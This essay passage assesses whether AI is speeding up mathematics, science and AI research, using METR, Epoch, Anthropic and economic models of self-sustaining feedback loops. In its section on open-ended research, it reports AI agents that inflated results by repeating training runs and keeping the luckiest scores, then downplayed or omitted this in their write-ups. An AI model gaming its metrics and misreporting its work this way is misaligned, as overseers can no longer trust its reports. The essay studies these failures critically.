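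Understanding the proof will take far longer. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a mathematician 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. Aaronson expects people to take years to extract the ideas. Even a readable proof may not match the one that the computer checked. Torres cites Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found such a mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI now describes its manuscripts as a form of raw research data, which experts still have to turn into scientific understanding.

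This is a bottleneck of the kind Chollet described, and it will slow mathematics a great deal if progress is measured by what people understand. It is less of an obstacle to AI, because once a computer has checked a theorem, an AI can use it in the next proof whether or not anyone has understood it. Alpöge's own timeline of the work behind his proof starts with a result that OpenAI released on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so a discovery by one company's AI helped another's within six weeks.

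### More papers and more results

Outside mathematics, a rise in the number of papers is poor evidence of faster progress. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) analysed the full text of about 70,000 papers in computer science, mathematics, economics and the natural sciences. The number of papers on AI had more than quadrupled in recent years, but the number in other fields had grown much less. Papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. Researchers who had been publishing since before 2020 put their names on more papers each year, but mostly because teams had grown. When Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, these researchers' output was roughly flat.

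Brand also had an AI model review 4,800 proofs from these papers. If researchers were using AI to check their work before posting it, errors that AI can find should have become rarer, but they were, if anything, more common in 2025 than in earlier years. Brand suggests that many scientists had not yet adopted the tools. Part of the steadiness he found may therefore reflect slow adoption rather than a limit on what AI can contribute. Much of his data also ends in 2025, before the surge in mathematics.

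### Experiments and trials

None of METR's records comes from a laboratory. METR notes that physicists, chemists and biologists mostly judge one another's work by its quality, and that the fields where a single number tracks progress are usually those where answers are easy to check. So nobody has tested claim 5 on experimental science as directly as on mathematics.

There is good reason to expect a smaller effect in these fields because, as Brand points out, researchers also have to test things in the physical world. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years to develop, with four spent on design and laboratory work and eight on patient trials. An AI that did the first part instantly would cut the total to eight years, making the process only 1.5 times faster. Doctors who want to know whether a drug helps people live five years longer have to wait five years.

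Progress can still speed up when trials remain slow. If one drug in ten succeeds in trials and AI raises this to two in ten by choosing better candidates, the same number of trials produces twice as many drugs. AI can also make some experiments unnecessary, as AlphaFold did for many measurements of protein shape, though few fields have a data archive like the one it learned from.

A single field can include both kinds of science. One of OpenAI's October results concerned whether quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together, is mathematically sound. A proof can settle that question, but only experiments can show whether the theory describes the world.

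### Which version of claim 5 survives

Claim 5 is no longer tenable as a claim about all of science. Between 2000 and August 2026, mathematicians solved one of the Clay Institute's seven problems. AI then helped to solve two more within eleven weeks. Both are also among the 18 problems on Smale's list, as is the Jacobian conjecture, which AI also helped to resolve. That makes three of Smale's problems resolved with AI's help in one year, compared with four resolved in the previous 27 years. Experts chose the problems on both lists for their importance long before AI could attempt them, so by Chollet's own standard the lists are a fairer test than counts of papers. But the lists are short, and one year of results does not show that mathematics will keep accelerating. The remaining problems may be much harder. Fortnow still thinks that P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field,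 needs techniques that AI will not find by itself.

A narrower version of Chollet's claim, that progress stays roughly linear in fields where a computer cannot check the answers, is still plausible. The main reason to believe it is that experiments are slow and expensive, since there is little direct evidence from 2026 for or against it. Fields also don't speed up just because a computer can check the answers, as METR's records for chess engines and fast training show. AI research has both checkable answers and slow, expensive experiments, since a computer can score a new model in minutes or hours, but researchers first need the chips and time to train it.

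## How far AI now does AI research

Chollet wrote in 2017 that future AIs would be no more able than any individual person to build an AI greater than themselves. By 2026 AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic, and outside researchers had begun to measure how much faster the company was improving its models. AI agents did much worse when Epoch AI gave them a whole research project.

### Code and experiments at Anthropic

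According to Anthropic's own figures in *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's products and systems by May 2026. The share had been a few percent before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude edit and run programs. The amount of code added per engineer per day was steady from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times its 2024 level.

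Research did not become eight times faster. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines of code and not their quality. Some of the new code also does work that nobody would have bothered with before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years, but although they were useful, they did not bring Anthropic's next model four years closer.

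Code is also only one ingredient of research. Suppose it has a weight of 40% and everything else, such as choosing experiments and waiting for results, has a weight of 60%. If research output is the weighted geometric mean of the two, eight times as much code gives about 2.3 times as much research (8^0.4). If code is a weaker substitute for everything else than this assumes, the weighted harmonic mean may be a better guide, and it gives about 1.5 times as much (1/(0.4/8 + 0.6)). Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise means coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done.

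In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions, and partly because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

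Experiments with a fixed goal give firmer evidence. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so these results are weak evidence of how much faster Anthropic can train its real models, but they show a model far outperforming a person at the same task.

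In a longer test, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored them by

(result − floor)/(ceiling − floor),

where the floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, and the agents reached 97%. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents also worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of computing. Their method did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

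Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had made a poor choice about what to do next, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. In an equal mix of good and poor choices by researchers, Mythos Preview's suggestion would be preferred roughly 42% of the time. These results suggest that the models' judgement was improving quickly but was still worse than the researchers'.

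### Longer tasks and steeper trends

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. In its original method, METR timed people on a set of mostly software tasks, had models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve of the form

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours and 21% of the time on tasks of 100 hours. A long horizon therefore does not mean that a model can work for that long without supervision.

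By Anthropic's account, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of 20 November, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The earlier doubling time was seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, but that figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

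The trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for METR's uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

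Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures. These were the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines many standard tests into a single score), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2 (a test of machine learning problems). Epoch fitted eight curves to the early part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a definite date.

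Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, all but WeirdML. The best overall fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the exact form of the acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that companies have not trained for, though it also has little data from before reasoning models. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

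This contradicts a forecast of steady linear progress, at least on these scales, but it is poor evidence that AI was improving AI. Progress sped up with the reasoning models of 2024, which human researchers had developed, and a new method can speed up progress once without causing further acceleration. Determining whether AI's help was now changing the pace required evidence from inside a company.

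### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

METR did this between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

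METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
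| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes every developer's models | 1.4 times |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old pace, making nearly two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. METR said the other figure, 1.4, may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less specialized for standard tests than other companies' models. The result also depends on models that the public has not seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone fit a different account, in which Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The newest internal models make that account hard to maintain.

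The inquiry's main weakness is that readers can't check much of its evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

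Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the risk of catastrophe from the July models to be low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

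### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have added about 0.72 and everything else about 0.18. METR's reasons for this estimate are redacted.

More computing power is the obvious alternative explanation. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models did not explain the change. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments. He uses a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

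software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is computing for experiments. To double progress with labour alone, L must rise about 3.5-fold. If computing rises in step with labour, both need only double.

On this reasoning, Tadepalli finds that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. The size of the correction depends on how much Anthropic's computing power for experiments actually grew. AI would also have indirectly caused some of that growth, since the extra chips would have been less useful without so many AI agents to run experiments on them.

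Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the inquiry, uses similar reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) to estimate how much faster the researchers themselves were working. A model's abilities depend on both better methods and more training computing, so if only the methods improve faster, they must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, so labour must rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. She settles on about ten times, with wide uncertainty, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research is faster.

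Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which is close, but METR distrusts people's estimates of their own speedup. Squaring also magnifies any mistake in Cotra's starting figure. If AI made methods improve only 1.5 times as fast, the same calculation would give a speedup of 2.25 times before allowing for harder discoveries.

Cotra's exponent for labour is 0.5 and Greenblatt's is 0.55. Yudkowsky's 2017 guess about researchers who think 1,000 times faster implied 0.57. All three are assumptions, but METR's finding supports the view that labour matters. Even by Tadepalli's calculation, the large supply of artificial labour still had a substantial effect. It should have made little difference if, as Chollet wrote, human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, stresses that whether such gains compound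 is a separate question.

### Failures at open-ended research

The AI agents in these studies usually had a clear target. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether agents could invent something themselves. The target was to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper that introduced it. Epoch gave each a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours on AI chips, but no internet access. The agents had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

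Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared results after similar amounts of time, Sol's share fell to 15%, and even this seems to have come from techniques that others had already published. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If chance alone makes scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. So a person would have to check all the agents' work, which removes some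 of the benefit of using them.

Newer models still fell short, although they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, partially reconstructing SDPO without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to use SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 failed to match the paper's result even when Epoch gave it the full text. So the agents had trouble both thinking of a difficult idea and carrying one out.

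The test has an important weakness as a comparison with people, because Epoch chose a human method that had already succeeded, and most human projects do not produce a result that good. Nobody gave a group of researchers the same starting point and 3,000 chip-hours to see how many would match it. The test also covered only one research problem. The results show that the agents could not do this project reliably, but not that a typical researcher would have done better.

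Models also did badly on tests of judgement. METR's November report included tasks without a checkable answer, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In the other, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

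Epoch AI has tried giving its own work to AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. In one attempt, AI failed every task one of Epoch's researchers gave it. In October 2026, the best models scored 65% on average in a later attempt, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

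Agents are very good at raising a score that someone else has chosen, especially when they can make many cheap attempts. They do badly when the score stops being a good guide to what people want. That happened when agents kept the luckiest training runs, and it may also explain why the 97% result did not transfer to larger models. Software has the same problem. METR found in March 2026 that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed automatic tests.

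### A model, a laboratory or an economy

At Anthropic, AI now does most of the coding and much of the work of running experiments. People still choose most of the problems and decide which results to trust. Anthropic describes setting the direction as a "single-digit fraction" of the work, but even a small fraction can limit how fast research goes. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 5% at their old speed, research would be only 20 times faster. Code review is already a limit of this kind at Anthropic, because its engineers cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

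No AI has yet built a better successor by itself, so Chollet's prediction about individual AIs has not failed. But he also expected an AI to contribute to research much as one more person does, and this now looks wrong. By METR's estimate, AI's help adds about 70% to the whole company's earlier pace of model improvement. Even if AI caused only 40% of the acceleration, it would add more than a third to that pace, which is more than any single employee contributes. AI's contribution comes from a great many copies of a few models, but a company cannot make copies of its best researcher.

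The system improving AI is therefore best described as a laboratory, meaning the models, the staff who direct them and the chips they use. The description has to include the staff because agents working without people produced little of value in Epoch's test. Chollet's candidate, civilization, is too broad, because Anthropic uses models that nobody outside the company can use, and it redacted METR's report to keep its methods from competitors. UberTool, Hanson's imaginary firm, likewise keeps its better tools to itself. Unlike UberTool, Anthropic has several close rivals, and all of these companies rely on the wider economy for chips, electricity and money.

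## Whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast. The pace could stay at that level, or each gain could make the next one come sooner. In claim 4, Chollet argued that self-improvement slows down because the parts of a system that do not improve hold back the parts that do. Economists have begun to estimate how large this effect is.

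In his 2017 reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster would make progress only 50 times faster, a figure that allowed for a bottleneck. He expected them to adapt by choosing smaller experiments that finished sooner. So he and Chollet agreed that there was a bottleneck but disagreed about its size.

### When the slowest part sets the pace

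Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made Chollet's point more precise in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They argued that even if machines take over most tasks, growth may depend on the essential tasks that remain hard to improve. Automated work becomes cheap and plentiful, so a growing share of spending goes to the other tasks. Under other assumptions, their model produces accelerating or even infinite growth. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) trace the economic study of self-improving AI back to this work.

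The result depends on how easily one input can replace another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, the inputs are like bicycle frames and wheels, and more wheels are useless without more frames. Between 0 and 1, more of one input helps, but only up to a ceiling. From 1 upwards there is no ceiling. If research needs thinking, L, and experiments, E, and both matter equally at the start, a common formula for its pace is

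(½·L^ρ + ½·E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The table shows how many times faster research becomes when only the thinking speeds up.

| Elasticity of substitution | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

Yudkowsky guessed that faster thinking would speed up progress 50-fold and faster computers at most fivefold. If 1,000 times more of both would make progress 1,000 times faster, his guesses fit an elasticity of substitution of about 0.88, with thinking mattering more than computers. This implies a limit on the speedup from faster thinking alone, as Chollet's argument requires, but the limit is about 4,000-fold. It would be about 300-fold if Yudkowsky had guessed 30 instead of 50. He called it a fallacy to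 treat something as harmless merely because it has a limit, and his example shows why the size of the limit matters.

### From better algorithms to better researchers

A large speedup does not necessarily sustain itself. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objected that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on insufficiently supported growth assumptions. Cunningham and eight other economists set out which quantities would support those assumptions. They asked whether AI could reach self-sustaining acceleration without more researchers or chips, a weaker condition than an explosion in the economists' strict sense.

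Their main feedback loop has three steps:

1. Better algorithms make AI more capable for the same amount of training computing.
2. More capable AI adds to the research effort.
3. More research effort produces better algorithms.

Each step has an elasticity, and progress accelerates by itself if

(capability gained from better algorithms) × (research effort gained from capability) × (return to research) > 1.

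The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which Bloom and colleagues measured in other industries. If the return is 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, or the next doubling will take longer. The whole condition is the same as a feedback strength above 1 in the growth equation.

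Cunningham and colleagues point out that Good's argument omits this test. Even if AI did all the research, progress could keep slowing if the difficulty of finding improvements rose faster than the AI's ability to find them.

### The calibration

To put numbers into the condition, they measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on this index than Claude Opus 4.7.

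| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year |
| Capability gained from better algorithms | 6.5 | How index scores rise with training computing |
| Research effort gained from capability | 0.09 | Staff reports of a fourfold gain in output, spread over 16 points |

The value of 6.5 means that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. It comes from data on computing because Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms and more computing raise capability in the same way. With a return to research of 1, the condition becomes

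research effort gained per point > 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15.

So each point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. At the start of that period, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting four times as much output. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. The product is therefore

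6.5 × 0.09 × 1 ≈ 0.59.

In one pass through the feedback loop, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. At 9% more research effort per point, that multiplies effort by about 1.85. But effort has to triple for the next tripling of efficiency to arrive as quickly as the last, so the rest of the increase must come from more people and chips.

Progress would slow if the number of people and chips stopped growing, but it would still be far from linear. Suppose doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress. Algorithmic efficiency would then rise about eightfold in three years, compared with 27-fold on the past trend and about fourfold if AI added nothing to research. A feedback strength of 0.59 is well above Chollet's linear growth but well short of an explosion.

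### Why the answer could change

The 9% figure is an average over a period in which AI went from helping little to helping a great deal. Future acceleration depends on how much the next point adds. If output doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, for example, each of the last four added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

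The other inputs are uncertain too. A fourfold gain in staff output is probably too high, and research effort also includes computing for experiments. But the figure for algorithmic progress may be too low, because it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. One estimate for the whole process of developing a model is tenfold a year. The table shows the product under different assumptions, with research effort still tripling each year.

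| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | AI doubled research effort | AI quadrupled research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Only one of the four products is above 1, and it uses the highest estimates of both the speed of algorithmic progress and AI's help. The evidence is therefore against a self-sustaining acceleration during the period it covers, but not strongly. In a METR note, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and say that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming.

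### People and experiments

The elasticities could also fall as AI improves. If models write code ever faster but people must still supply the judgement, each additional copy of a model will contribute less. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that this already happens, and that waste and repetition increase as developers add agents and computing power. It compares the effect to the "complexity brake" described by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Chollet made much the same argument about science.

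Computing for experiments is the bottleneck that economists have studied most closely. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily researchers and computing can replace each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to wages. They reasoned that if companies responded by using far more computing per employee, computing must be able to replace researchers easily.

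Their data gave an elasticity of substitution between computing and labor of 2.58, meaning that each 1% fall in the price of computing relative to wages went with a rise of about 2.6% in computing per employee. On this estimate, a large supply of artificial researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully.

But the leading models had also grown, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, treating each experiment as the size of a training run for the latest models. Although computing was cheaper, these runs had grown so much that each experiment had become more expensive. The elasticity was now −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless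 without extra experiments.

The two estimates have opposite implications. If the elasticity is above 1, algorithms could improve explosively with a fixed supply of chips once AI can replace researchers, provided that ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, this could happen only if a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

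Their data are too weak to decide between the two. They had 27 yearly observations from four companies, and they assumed that research computing was always one third of training computing. The number of full-scale experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could badly distort the estimate near zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used to develop models in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would affect the results only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

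The speedup from AI could be large even if the elasticity is below 1. With an elasticity of 0.8, infinitely fast thinkers could make research 16 times as fast (see the first table). This speedup could not sustain itself, but it would produce 16 years of progress in one year for as long as the easy discoveries lasted.

### Data and scale

Better data may account for many of the improvements that researchers credit to better algorithms. Filtering out poor text is mostly a one-time gain. Models also need new problems to practise on, so data might become a bottleneck, or it might become part of the feedback loop, since AI could help write those problems.

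Some methods also help only when a company trains a very large model. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula,

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computing. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more. An AI confined to a fixed set of chips would soon stop improving. They add that researchers may have found so many methods of this kind because they expected to have more computing each year. If chips stopped increasing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale.

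Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, agrees that methods that help more at larger scales weaken the case for an explosion driven by software alone. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but four times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger. Someone who measured the benefit only after years of growth in computing power would credit the method with gains that depended on the extra chips. Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure progress every few months, which would make both this error and the method's effect on the feedback loop small. Nobody outside the companies can check this, and he asks them to publish the data.

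### Improvements that run out

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. People pick more slowly but can reach the whole tree. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

λ·e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ)·e^(−h),

where h and a measure the picking done by people and by agents. Suppose the robot can reach half the apples and picks ten times as fast as people for the same money.

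| Spending | Apples left by agents alone | Apples left by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 52% | 74% |
| $7,000 | 50% | 50% |
| $20,000 | 50% | 14% |

Agents do much better at first but then stop making progress, while people continue. Hiring a second agent does not help, because it can reach only the same apples. In this model, each new generation of AI brings a jump in progress followed by a stall, not a permanent speedup.

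A public contest to train a small language model in the least time shows something similar. Participants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes between May 2024 and early 2026. One human invention, a training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%, while two of the AI contributions each saved only about 1%. In a separate test on the same task, AI agents made cheap gains at first but levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain.

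AI could still become self-improving if the improvements it finds enable the next generation to find ones that it could not. Cunningham and Shetty state this condition in terms of METR's time horizon. Each doubling of one generation's horizon must enable it to more than double the horizon of the next. Whether it can depends on how many improvements are just beyond what current AI can find. AI's ability in mathematics improved quickly during 2026, but its ability in AI research was still limited when Epoch asked agents to invent a training method.

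Some parts of AI development also have limited room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity cannot become more than twice as fast on that chip. If two processes each take half of the computing and AI reduces one's share to almost nothing, total efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect such effects to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates by itself for a while and then slows down.

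### Acceleration in some abilities only

The loop only requires AI to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad abilities, which are useful across the economy. Progress in narrow abilities could speed up while broad ones kept improving at their old pace, perhaps because developers lacked data on real work. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term. It would probably include mathematics and programming as well as algorithms.

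This would refute claim 4, because AI research would be a self-improving system that did not slow down. But it could leave drug trials and most people's jobs much as they were, as Chollet's argument about surroundings would suggest. The effects might not stay within AI research, though. An AI built only to score well on research tests might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost any kind of work.

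### Loops through money and chips

The calculation so far assumes that AI cannot affect the number of chips. But better models earn money, which buys more chips, which train better models. Chollet described a similar process, in which AI contributes to civilization and civilization then uses it to build better AI. He expected this process to be roughly linear, but it is also a feedback loop, and it adds to the one inside the laboratory.

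Feedback loops that would each fade alone can sustain each other. Suppose 1% better algorithms speed up algorithmic progress by 0.6% and chip accumulation by 0.5%, while 1% more chips speed up chip accumulation by 0.6% and algorithmic progress by 0.5%. Each effect is too weak alone, but if algorithms improve by 1% and the number of chips also rises by 1%, the pace of each increases by 1.1% and growth accelerates. Davidson, Basil Halperin and co-authors worked out the general rule for networks of feedback loops in 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI.

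They have not yet estimated the economic loop, but their other values imply roughly how strong it must be. If the research loop contributes 0.59, the economic loop has to contribute the remaining 0.41. For training compute alone, that means spending on new chips must rise by about 6% for each point on the index (6.5 × 0.063 ≈ 0.41). AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which is very roughly 10% per point over the year and a half or so in which Claude gained 16 points.

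This rough calculation makes the economic loop look strong enough to sustain itself, but it probably overstates the loop's strength. Revenue also grew because more people heard about AI and learned to use it, and investors funded much of the spending on chips. A company's revenue cannot keep tripling every year once it is a large part of the economy. The loop is also slow, because chip factories, data centres and power stations take time to build.

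It also provokes resistance, as Chollet predicted. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. The companies may build elsewhere, but that takes time.

### Naam's weaker loop

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, and expects progress to be very fast compared with other technologies. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he uses a model from Cunningham and colleagues to argue that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' own figures imply that the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger (0.15/0.09).

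The step from capability to research effort can account for the whole difference. Cunningham and colleagues derived their figure of 9% a point from what Anthropic's staff reported, but they also describe a method based on spending. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI by 0.15 to 0.3, a factor that converts an increase in AI's quality into an equivalent increase in its quantity. If running AI takes a tenth of the research budget, this method gives 1.5% to 3% a point, a tenth to a fifth of the threshold. The staff reports would give the same range if AI had multiplied staff output by 1.3 to 1.6 instead of by four.

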